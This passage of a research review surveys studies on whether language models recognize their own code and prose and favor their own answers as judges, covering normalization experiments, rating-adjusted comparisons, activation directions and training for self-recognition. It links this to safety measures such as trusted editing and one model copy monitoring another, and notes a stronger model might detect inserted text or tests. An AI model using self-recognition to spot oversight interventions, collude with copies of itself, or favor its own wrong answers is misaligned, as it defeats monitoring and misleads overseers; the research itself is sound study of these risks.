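The researchers reran the tests and found that every core model's solutions passed or failed exactly as before. This check is worth copying because an early version of their program broke some import statements. They also excluded pairs that had become identical, which made up 7–11% of GPT-5's pairs and 26–33% of the pairs in three other sets. Including them would have pulled every score toward 50%, because a judge can only guess between identical solutions. If 28% of the pairs were identical, a judge that was right on 60% of the rest would score about 57% overall.

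The table shows all twelve retested results. The last two columns give the scores of the best rule and the trained classifier on the normalized code.

| Judge | Solution to find | Original | Normalized | Best rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Its own, vs. Grok | 81.9% | 45.2% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude Haiku | Its own, vs. GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemini | Its own, vs. GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
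| DeepSeek | Its own, vs. GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 85.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemini | Claude Haiku's, vs. DeepSeek | 77.3% | 46.5% | 51.6% | 65.4% |
| Gemini | DeepSeek's, vs. Claude Haiku | 27.1% | 50.3% | 51.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Haiku's, vs. GPT-5 | 67.2% | 47.4% | 84.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini's, vs. GPT-5 | 76.2% | 57.8% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus's, vs. Gemini Flash Lite | 7.8% | 39.2% | 72.0% | 80.4% |
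| GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini Flash Lite's, vs. Claude Opus | 31.1% | 45.5% | 72.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's, vs. MiMo | 41.3% | 43.6% | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | MiMo's, vs. Qwen | 41.3% | 49.4% | 56.4% | 58.1% |

Ten of the twelve normalized results are statistically indistinguishable from chance after correction. They include the only result that had clearly beaten every rule before normalization, which fell from 76.2% to 57.8%.

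GPT-5's result against Grok settles much of the question about length and documentation. After normalization, GPT-5's solutions were still usually longer, and the rule "choose the longer solution" still scored 85.2%. GPT-5 itself dropped to 45.2% as a judge, so it had probably been following the docstrings and comments. The length rule therefore didn't best describe the judge, even though it had scored highest on the original code. DeepSeek also stopped favoring GPT-5's solutions once the documentation was removed, although they remained longer.

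The two results that stay below chance are consistent with a preference for longer solutions. Claude Haiku picked the longer normalized solution in 64.5% of its pairs with GPT-5, but its own was longer in only 16%. A judge that chose the longer solution at that rate regardless of author would score about 40%, within the margin of error of the observed 35.3%. On the Opus pair, GPT-5.3-Codex attributed the longer solution to Opus 60.5% of the time, but Opus wrote it in only 27% of pairs.

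The classifier scored 93–96% on GPT-5's pairs, which shows that normalized code still contains plenty of information about its author, but the judges didn't use it when asked to recognize their own code. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, the classifier reached only 65.4%, so a judge had much less information to use.

Other studies confirm that trained classifiers don't need comments to identify which model wrote a program, so normalizing code doesn't make it anonymous. Barkhordar and Thapa cite *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), in which a classifier choosing among five models was right for 95% of C programs and lost about seven points when the researchers removed the comments. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports that attribution still works after comment removal and heavy rewriting, and credits regularities in program structure and data flow.

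### Judging quality without names

The last task tests self-preference. A model sees its own solution and another model's, without being told who wrote either, and picks the better one. To account for real differences in quality, Barkhordar and Thapa had both models judge the same pairs and added a neutral judge that had written neither solution.

Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of 254 pairs. On the same pairs, Gemini, the neutral judge, chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek chose it 64.2% of the time. The calculation is:

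- Claude Haiku's component: 75.2 − 63.4 = +11.8 points
- DeepSeek's component: 63.4 − 64.2 = −0.8 points
- Total: 75.2 − 64.2 = +11.0 points

A positive component means that a judge favored its own solution more than Gemini did. DeepSeek's component is slightly negative because it chose Claude's solution slightly more often than Gemini did. Gemini's 63.4% cancels out of the total, which is the difference between how often Claude and DeepSeek chose Claude's solution.

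A difference in correctness doesn't explain the result. On the 228 pairs in which both solutions passed the tests or both failed, the total was +11.4. This is the only clear case of self-preference among the four pairs of models:

| Model X vs. model Y | X chosen by X | X chosen by neutral judge | X chosen by Y | X's component | Y's component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku vs. DeepSeek | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% | +11.8 | −0.8 | +11.0 |
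| Claude Haiku vs. Gemini | 45.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% | −2.7 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini vs. DeepSeek | 66.3% | 72.9% | 61.6% | −6.7 | +11.4 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5 vs. DeepSeek | 70.9% | 70.5% | 71.8% | +0.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 |

The components depend heavily on which model is the neutral judge. In the comparison of Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek's component is +11.4, which is as large as Claude Haiku's against DeepSeek and remains significant after correction. Yet DeepSeek chose its own solution in only 38.4% of those pairs. The neutral judge was Claude Haiku, which favors documented code so strongly that DeepSeek looks biased toward its own terse code by comparison.

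The total avoids that problem. Any preference the two models share cancels out of it, but a difference between their preferences does not. If Claude Haiku rates docstrings more highly than DeepSeek does, the total will be positive even if neither model favors its own work.

Claude Haiku does prefer code with docstrings. When only one of the two solutions in its comparison with DeepSeek had a docstring, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time, while Gemini, judging the same pairs, chose it 70% of the time. When Claude judged Gemini's code against DeepSeek's, with none of its own involved, it still chose the documented solution 76% of the time. If the two sets of pairs are comparable, about 6 of the 14 percentage points between Claude and Gemini reflect a general preference for docstrings. The other 8 could come from other features of Claude's style or from something more specific to its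 own code.

Two further results support style as the explanation. Claude showed no preference for its own solutions against Gemini, which documents everything. On normalized code, Claude's component against DeepSeek fell from +11.8 to −1.1. The total was still +4.3 points, but this isn't significant with 184 pairs.

Such preferences also affect how models judge human-written code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether such code was correct, before and after changes that don't affect its behavior. Adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs raised the share of correct programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 64.2% to 82.8%, but lowered the share of incorrect programs it rejected from 80.7% to 65.3%. Its balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the comment mostly made it more likely to accept programs, whether or not they were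 correct. Replacing variable names with long random strings also made it accept more programs of both kinds. Renaming variables during normalization may therefore shift verdicts by itself, although it affects both solutions in a pair.

Favoring documentation isn't always a fault in a judge. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers' choices. The judges gave explanations more weight than developers did in chat-based coding, but undervalued clear, explicit code in edits and autocompletion. In the self-preference test, however, the prompt instructed the judges to ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless they affected correctness, so a judge that followed it would not have favored a solution for its docstring.

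### What to report

Besides balanced accuracy, both yes-rates and simple rules scored on the same items, all discussed earlier, Barkhordar and Thapa recommend the following:

- Report how often the judge picks each position, and randomize the order of names separately.
- When a judge has to find both authors of a pair, report how often its two answers fit together.
- Count only replies that consist of the answer alone. GPT-5 sometimes replied "Sorry, I can't help with that", and a program that searched replies for the letter A would count this as a vote for Solution A.
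- After normalizing, count the pairs that have become identical before reading a score near 50% as chance.

### Limits of the study

GPT-5 is the only flagship among the five core models, and it already had successors when the study appeared. The other four are small or fast versions, except for one older open-weight model. Stronger models may recognize their code better. St. Amand and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own text at least about 80% of the time in each of four domains, including coding. But they didn't control for length or correctness, and the coding part used only 50 problems, so their scores don't establish whether the larger models could still recognize their own code after it was normalized.

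Normalization removed every cue at once, so it can't show which one each judge used. GPT-5's result against Grok is evidence against length, but it doesn't distinguish between docstrings, comments and variable names. Code full of names like v0 may also look unlike anything a model would write, which could make a judge guess even if it had recognized the original. Removing one feature at a time would answer both questions. Most of the reruns also took place six months after the originals, so updates to the models may have affected the comparison.

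The ten results near chance rule out only large effects. Their 95% confidence intervals extend as far as 14 points from 50%, so some of these judges could still have a modest ability to identify normalized code. The findings also apply only to models not trained for the task. Training can greatly improve self-recognition, so the findings offer limited reassurance about using one copy of a model to monitor another.

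The core models' MBPP solutions average only 7–20 lines, and self-preference may be stronger on harder problems. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* used competition problems from LiveCodeBench and asked judges whether a program would pass individual tests. GPT-5 wrongly approved 38.0% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for code by unrelated models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 38.0% and 22.3%.

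GPT-5 fails mostly on hard tests, where mistakes are difficult to spot, and this inflates its ratio of 20 to 1. But when the researchers kept only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to approve its own failures as the other model's. This could happen without GPT-5 recognizing its own code or preferring docstrings, because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it again when judging. Across twelve judges, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter.

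## Self-recognition in prose after length and quality are controlled

Barkhordar and Thapa could strip the style from a program and then test that it still worked. Prose has no equivalent test, because rewriting an answer can change its meaning, and people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Researchers have had to control for length and quality less directly, for example by trimming texts or comparing models that users rate equally highly.

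### Picking the better answer

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. The researchers had ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, write questions that should help each model recognize its own answers. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. After the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, each model had to pick its own answer from two, three or five candidates.

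To compare tests with different numbers of candidates, they assume that a judge gives each answer a normally distributed score, adds a fixed bonus X to its own, and picks the highest. With two candidates, its accuracy is Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bonus of 1 gives 76% accuracy with two candidates and 63% with three, so these two accuracies reflect the same ability.

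Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time, so both models usually claimed Opus's answer as their own. Across all ten models, weaker models tended to claim the answers of stronger ones, in an order that resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked the judges which answer they preferred. This fits a quality heuristic, in which judges claim whichever answer they prefer.

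The heuristic may not explain everything. The accuracies of Opus and GPT-3.5 add up to 118%, not 100%, so each model chose its own answers somewhat more often than the other model chose them. Stock openings and refusals account for part of this. With answers capped at 100 words, Llama 3 70B was right 88% of the time when its own answer contained a refusal, 80% when it began with a stock opening, and 67% when it had neither. Opus scored 62% on answers with neither, and the other eight models scored between 37% and 55%.

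The general pattern also held when answers were capped at 100 and 250 words. Answers under the same cap can differ in length, though, so judges may still have been choosing the longer one.

### Naming the author

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model was then given the texts one at a time. In one task it classified each text as its own or not, and in the other it picked the author from a list of all ten models.

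On the yes-or-no question, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. Only a tenth of the texts were the judge's own, so always answering "no" would score 90%, and the paper counts any lower score as a failure. That is the wrong standard for recognition, because a judge that claimed 80% of its own texts and only 20% of the others would also fail. Its accuracy would be 80%, but so would its balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for always answering "no".

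The paper also reports that every model had an F1 score below 30%. This is stronger evidence against recognition, but it doesn't rule it out either. A judge that claimed 70% of its own texts and 34% of the others would have an F1 of 29% and a balanced accuracy of 68%. The yes-or-no results do show that the models differed widely in how often they claimed a text. Most almost always answered "no", GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts, and Gemini claimed most of the long ones.

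The naming task has a clearer baseline, since guessing would score 10%. The models scored between 10% and 11% on both sets of texts. They attributed 97.7% of the long texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a long text. One of these, GPT-4.1, named itself every time, so it would get all of its own texts right even if it couldn't recognize them.

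A model that finds its own writing familiar can still fail this task, because it also has to identify its own name on the list. GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name on the grounds that no such model existed. GLM-4.5 answered "Claude" half the time when asked who it was. The other nine models always named the right family, however, so most of the failures must have another cause. The reasoning that some models wrote before answering suggests that the cause is reputation, since it often linked polished writing to GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini.

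In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because it contained the pattern "not merely X but Y". The text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. GPT-5 had identified a real stylistic habit but assigned it to the wrong model, much as GPT-5.3-Codex did when it attributed documented code to Claude Opus.

### Comparing models with equal ratings

St. Amand and colleagues measured how much recognition depends on the strength of the opponent. They tested 21 models from seven developers on 250 prompts, made up of 100 from real chatbot conversations, 50 safety-related questions, 50 coding problems and 50 requests to summarize how-to articles. Three models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 24 judges.

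They compared the pairwise and individual formats and also varied where the judge saw the texts. In the user-tag format, the user's message contains the texts and the question. In the assistant-tag format, the texts appear as the judge's own earlier replies. The user then says that another model's text has replaced one of them or, in the individual version, that this may have happened. The assistant-tag format resembles trusted editing, a safety measure in which a weaker but trusted model rewrites part of a stronger model's output.

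The measure of quality was each model's rating on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which is based on users' votes. A lead of 100 points on this scale means winning about 64% of the votes. In the pairwise user-tag format, the average judge recognized its own text 60% of the time against an equally rated opponent. A line fitted to accuracy by rating difference predicts 75% against an opponent rated 100 points lower and 45% against one rated 100 points higher.

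The recognition and preference questions also gave similar results. In the pairwise format, how often judges preferred their own text accounted for 61–89% of the variation in how often they recognized it, depending on the task. In the individual format, the range was 4–75%. These figures use each judge's averages on a task, so they don't show that a judge preferred the same texts it recognized.

The next table shows regression estimates of accuracy against an equally rated opponent for seven of the judges. The figures for the individual format are balanced accuracies.

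| Judge (Arena rating) | Pairwise, user tag | Individual, user tag | Pairwise, assistant tag | Individual, assistant tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B (1402) | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (1448) | 75.0% | 51.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (1447) | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (1211) | 64.3% | 55.4% | 56.8% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1453) | 54.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% | 52.4% |
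| GPT-4.1 (1413) | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (1360) | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Average of all judges | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Adjusting for ratings changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more in every domain before the adjustment, but nearly all of its opponents had lower ratings, so simply choosing the better text would look like self-recognition. Its estimated accuracy against an equally rated opponent is 72%. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on several tasks because every opponent was better, yet its adjusted score is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This estimate is uncertain because Llama's closest rated opponent was 82 points above it, so the regression has to extrapolate beyond the data.

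The average of 60% is more informative than any single row. If all judges had the same preference, whether for accuracy, length or headings, the two results for each pair of models would cancel, and the average at equal ratings would be about 50%. The extra ten points in the pairwise format must therefore come from judges differing in ways that favor their own texts.

Recognition would have this effect, but so would each judge preferring the style it writes in. Distinctive habits can also make a model's answers easier to recognize. GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of the safety questions, and it recognized its own answers to them much better when shown them individually than in pairs. It might have done as well by labeling every refusal as its own.

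St. Amand and colleagues also limited the comparisons to opponents within 20 rating points of the judge. Some judges still scored above chance, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pairwise format, but few comparisons remained. Many of those were between models from the same developer, whose styles may be unusually similar.

Two models with equal ratings may still differ in length, since one may earn its rating with long answers and the other with accurate ones. The summarization prompt asked for a "very long and detailed" paragraph, which lets length vary by model, and Qwen 3.0 80B had its best result, about 95%, on those summaries. The study reports no score for a "choose the longer text" rule, but it released the texts and verdicts, so other researchers could score the rule without querying any model.

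The quality heuristic alone is a problem for some safety measures. Developers may insert a weaker model's text into a stronger model's conversation to correct the stronger model's output or test how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. If the stronger model can tell that the text is worse than its own, it may detect the intervention even if it doesn't recognize its own style.

### Trimming texts to the same length

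Ackerman and Panickssery did control for length. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. The model wrote summaries or extracted information for CNN/DailyMail, XSUM and Dolly (a set of instructions with human answers), and continued a passage for SAD. Its writing was compared with that of people and, depending on the dataset, up to six other models.

They tried two ways of equalizing length, keeping only pairs that were already equally long and cutting all texts to the same number of characters. In the second method they shortened every text, because otherwise a judge could have told the authors apart by which text broke off in the middle. Both methods gave similar results, and they used the second because it left more texts.

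On trimmed pairs, Llama 3 could still tell its own text from human text, though usually less well than before trimming. Against other models' texts, its accuracy fell to or near chance. The exception was text by the base version of Llama 3, which has not been trained to act as a chatbot and sometimes produces gibberish.

The paper's appendix contains scores for two simple rules on the pairs with human text, though it doesn't present them as baselines. One is the share of pairs in which Llama's own text was longer before trimming. (The caption labels this as the share in which it was shorter, which contradicts the length ratios printed beside it.) The other is the share in which Llama's own text was more predictable to Llama, measured by perplexity. The last column gives Llama's own results on trimmed texts in the individual format.

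| Source | Choose the longer text | Choose the text with lower perplexity | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 98% | 80% | 57.2% |
| XSUM | 96% | 54% | 61.0% |
| Dolly | 32% | 64% | 52.3% |
| SAD | 83% | 99% | 65.8% |

Llama scores significantly above chance for every source except Dolly, but the perplexity rule beats it on three of the four. The model evidently wasn't using perplexity, since the correlation between relative perplexity and its pairwise choices didn't exceed 0.16 in any comparison and was close to zero against human text.

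On the Dolly dataset, where people wrote longer answers than Llama did, Llama wrongly picked the longer text as its own, and its accuracy rose once the texts were trimmed. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that Llama's use of length might reflect real knowledge of its outputs, because the base model used length in the wrong direction, treating shorter texts as its own. But a model that knew how long its own Dolly answers tended to be would not have picked the longer text there. At best, Llama had a general idea that it writes more than people do.

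On trimmed texts, the base model performed at or near chance. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model probably learns to recognize its writing during the training that turns it into a chatbot, when it is exposed to its own outputs. That would explain the difference, but a base model is also worse at answering direct questions, so it might have failed even if the texts were familiar.

### Signals inside the model

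Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the source of the verdicts in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. They took 290 pairs in which Llama 3 had correctly identified both its own text and the human one. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations on human texts from those on Llama's texts. This gave them a direction, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activations, subtract from them or remove. They also removed components related to simple replies such as "A" or "Yes".

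Adding this direction around layer 16 of 32 made Llama identify essentially every text as its own, and subtracting it made Llama identify every text as not its own. With the direction added, Llama identified a news article about election lawsuits as its own writing. The effect was fairly specific to authorship, since adding the direction at that layer didn't change answers on an unrelated task about recognizing names. Removing the direction lowered the probability that Llama would identify a text as its own from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written it.

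The direction therefore affects whether Llama claims a text, but the evidence that it identifies the texts Llama wrote is much weaker. Llama's own texts activated the direction slightly more than human texts did. But among texts with the same kind of author, that activation correlated only weakly with Llama's answer (an absolute correlation of about 0.11 to 0.14). Removing the direction while Llama read the texts made it less confident in the right answer in 53–58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

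The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technical. Many chatbots write in that cheerful manner, which would explain why Llama can distinguish its own text from human text but not from other models' text.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found a far stronger signal in activations. They had four small models each summarize 8,192 BBC articles in one or two sentences, so that the machine and human summaries were similar in length. They averaged a model's activations over each summary and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's own summaries from the human ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUROC was 99.99% when the model's input included the article and 99.16% when it contained only the summary. Classifiers trained on one news topic also worked on others.

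Perplexity alone reached 99.19% with the article but only 47.86% without it, so the classifier was using something other than how predictable the text was overall. It may still have been using style, which activations also encode. Shan, Lee and Hao found that style is usually enough to separate human from machine text.

This experiment shows what researchers can read from a model, which may be quite different from what the model uses to answer a question. Ardoin and colleagues trained their classifier on thousands of labeled summaries and didn't need the model's own answers. When Ackerman and Panickssery asked a closely related model about single BBC summaries, it was right 61% of the time. The two experiments used different summaries and slightly different models, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. There was a similar gap for code, where the trained classifier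 identified authors that the judges could not.

The word "self" in the Ardoin paper's title may also be inaccurate. The paper's test separated one model's text from human text, so the signal could be a general mark of machine writing. Running the same summaries through a second model would help to check this. If the second model's activations separated them equally well, the signal would not depend on a model reading its own text.

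### The assistant as the author

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) tested whether a model recognizes its own writing across different roles. Asvin G. had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write one-sentence summaries of news articles in 22 roles, including a librarian, a dragon and a pirate, then asked the model, in its usual role as an assistant, whether it had written each one.

The model claimed as its own 89% of the summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. It claimed 85–88% of the summaries it had written as an assistant and almost none of the human ones. It was about as willing to claim summaries by its own base version. In this test, the model appears to have recognized text that sounds like the assistant, whether or not the assistant wrote it.

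G. also measured how uncertain the model was about each next word as it read. For each role p, the calculation compares its uncertainty as the assistant with its uncertainty when playing that role:

ΔH = H(assistant reading p's text) − H(p reading p's text)

Here H is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many next words seem plausible. The larger the gap, the less often the assistant claimed the role's summaries as its own (r = −0.81 across the 22 roles). Familiarity alone doesn't explain the answers, because the model predicted memorized passages, such as well-known lines of Shakespeare, with very little uncertainty and still disclaimed them.

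The judge can also play a role. As a pirate, the model said it had written 97% of the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's. The gap above doesn't predict these answers for the more distinctive roles. A better predictor is how much less uncertain the model is when reading the text in its current role than when reading it as the assistant. G. also tried replacing the assistant with 22 other roles in this comparison, and for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the assistant was among the three roles that gave the best predictions.

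G. interprets this as the model implicitly comparing two explanations, that its current role wrote the text or that the assistant did. The evidence is correlational, with only 30 summaries per role, and no experiment has shown that the model makes this comparison. Pirate talk is also easy to spot, so a list of typical pirate words might predict many of the same verdicts.

The definition of "own" matters for other studies. A test that counts every text from the same model as its own would score the disclaimed pirate summaries as errors. If a test compares only assistant text with human text, a judge could score well by recognizing the assistant style, even if another company's chatbot could have written the text.

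### Training judges to recognize themselves

A model that doesn't use the cues in its own text can learn to use them. St. Amand and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to answer the authorship question correctly, using 100 examples from one kind of task at a time. They then tested the models on the other kinds. The table shows the average change in pairwise accuracy across training runs, in percentage points.

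| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Safety questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Conversations | +15 | +30 | +18 |

The paper concludes that recognition transfers between tasks. This is true on average, but Qwen became worse at recognizing its own summaries and its answers to safety questions. If training had taught it a general description of its own style, its accuracy should not have fallen. A cue such as length could produce both the gains and the losses, because a model may write more than its opponent on one task and less on another. The study didn't identify which cues the models had learned.

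Training the models to recognize their own text also made them prefer it. After training on conversations, Qwen preferred its own text 47 points more often in the pairwise format, Llama 31 points and GPT-OSS 5 points. The models also ranked answers from AlpacaEval. After training on pairs of conversations, GPT-OSS moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen by 0.45. Llama moved its own answers down after five of its seven training runs, even though it had favored its own text more when choosing between two texts.

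To test whether authorship or style caused the shift, St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS to label Qwen's text as its own. GPT-OSS then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. In the reverse experiment, they trained Qwen to label text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B as its own, and Qwen ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. They argue that a judge prefers whichever author it has learned to identify as itself.

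The experiment can't quite establish that GPT-OSS's rankings shifted because it believed it had written Qwen's text. Training it to pick that text as its own also teaches it to respond to Qwen's style, and the habit could carry over to a ranking task without any belief about authorship. The length control in the original summarization study showed a similar carry-over. A useful comparison would be to train GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's. If its rankings shifted just as much, the shift would not depend on GPT-OSS claiming the text as its own.

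### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of opponent. Human text is the easiest to reject, which probably helped GPT-4 in the original summarization study. The strength of a model opponent also matters, so a study that tests a leading model against weaker ones will report impressive recognition, while one that tests a small model against stronger ones may report none.

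The format also matters, much more for some models than for others. At equal ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 75% in pairs to 51% on single texts, while GPT-4.1 rises from 53% to 60%. Placing the texts in the judge's earlier replies raises Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 54% to 69% in pairs but lowers Qwen 3.0 80B from 78% to 72%. A developer who wants to know whether a model would notice edits to its own replies therefore needs to test it in that format.

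Studies of single texts differ in what they measure. Bai and colleagues recorded the model's answer, so a model that always said "no" could not show any recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery compared the probability of "yes" on Llama's text with the probability on its opponent's text, so a model can score well even if it answers "no" to both. Their method is better at detecting a weak signal, while recorded answers show whether the signal would affect what the model does. The prompts also differed. St. Amand and colleagues told the judge that half of the texts were its own, which gives a cautious model more reason to answer "yes".

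The same judge's results vary with the kind of text. Claude Opus 4.1 did well on single summaries, conversations and safety answers, but noticeably worse on single pieces of code. Many models did well on safety questions, especially those that reason before answering, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance.

Finally, training makes some models less likely than others to claim authorship. Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may deliberately train commercial models not to recognize themselves, so that they won't appear self-aware. In their study, GPT-5's written reasoning favored "no" on the grounds that claiming a text without certainty was unwise. Such caution can hide an ability to recognize one's own text that a different prompt or a hundred training examples would reveal.

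## Separating self-preference from better answers

A judge that picks its own answers may have written the better ones. To find out how often its answers were better, researchers have used tasks with checkable answers, verdicts from other models, and control pairs that leave out the judge's own answer.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and programming exercises with strict tests (MBPP+). Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and could call a tie.

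The main measure uses only pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the opponent's is right:

harmful self-preference = (pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer) / (all pairs in which only the opponent is right)

Chen and colleagues average this over the seven opponents. They also measure legitimate self-preference, which is the share of a judge's votes for its own answer in which that answer was right, counting only cases where exactly one answer is right.

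Models that did better on the tasks voted for themselves more often (r = 0.77 to 0.82), and most of these votes were justified. On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself went to a correct answer. But a high percentage doesn't rule out bias. A model that is right in 95% of these pairs and always votes for itself would score 95% on this measure, even though its harmful self-preference is 100%, meaning it votes for itself every time it is wrong.

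When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong, it picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Less capable models generally did so less often, though this relation was weaker on MBPP+. The paper contrasts the 86% with the model's 55% self-preference rate across all MATH500 pairs, but the 55% includes pairs in which both answers were right and a tie was the natural verdict. The paper also counts a win in one answer order and a tie in the other as a win, which may raise the rate at which models pick their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with probabilities, the same model gave its wrong answers an average probability of 54% on MATH500 and 62% on MMLU.

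Strong models err mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot and the judge may repeat them. These two explanations for GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench therefore apply here too. Checking answers against a key can't distinguish either possibility from self-preference. It doesn't rule out length bias either, since a judge that is biased toward long answers will pick its own wrong answer whenever it is longer. Chen and colleagues name length bias as a separate problem and don't study it.

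Harmful self-preference also fell when models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and it was lower still in models trained to reason at length. Those models had gone through extra training, however, so they differed in more than the amount of reasoning.

### Gold judgments for open-ended tasks

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. A gold judgment, which is an independent estimate of which answer is better, can take its place. In the code study, the gold judgment came from a single neutral judge. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 items each from AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (which tests whether answers are truthful) and a German-English translation set.

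Their DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold judges' win rate for the same answers. In theory,

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here σ is the logistic function, δ is how much better the judge's own answer is than the other answer, and b is the judge's bias toward its own answer. If the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), a bias of 0.5 raises the judge's win rate from 50% to 62%, a DBG of +12 points. If the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 2), the same bias raises the win rate only from 88% to 92%. DBG scores from closely matched models therefore can't be compared directly with scores from badly mismatched ones.

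Subtracting the gold judgment can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% on the same pairs. Comparing these two rates suggests that Qwen favors itself, but the gold judges gave its answers 54.5%, so its DBG is −2.2.

The DBG score falls with size, from +41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to +2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, both against Llama 3.1 70B. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models show more harmful self-preference, but the two measures count different things. With clear-cut verdicts, Roytburg and colleagues show that the gap between a judge's win rate for itself and the rate it deserves equals

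(1 − A)·H − A·(1 − R)

where A is the share of pairs its answer deserves to win, H is how often it votes for itself when it deserves to lose, and R is how often it does so when it deserves to win. A strong model with A = 90%, H = 80% and R = 95% has a gap of only +3.5 points, because it rarely deserves to lose. A weak model that deserves to win 10% of pairs and flips a coin every time has a gap of +40.

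Qwen2.5-0.5B's +41.7 is probably of this second kind. When Roytburg and colleagues reused the AlpacaEval data, the model gave its own losing answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' losing answers 50.0%. It judged badly but showed no sign of favoring itself. Random judging can also have the opposite effect and hide bias, since a judge that picks at random gets a DBG of zero if its own answers are better in half of its pairs.

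The gold judges may have tastes of their own. Suppose the two answers are equally good and the judge's own is longer. The judge has no preference for itself, but its liking for length leads it to pick the longer answer 69% of the time. The result depends on the gold judges:

| Gold judges' taste for length | Gold win rate | Judge's win rate | DBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 69% | +19 |
| Same as the judge's | 69% | 69% | 0 |
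| Stronger than the judge's | 77% | 69% | −8 |

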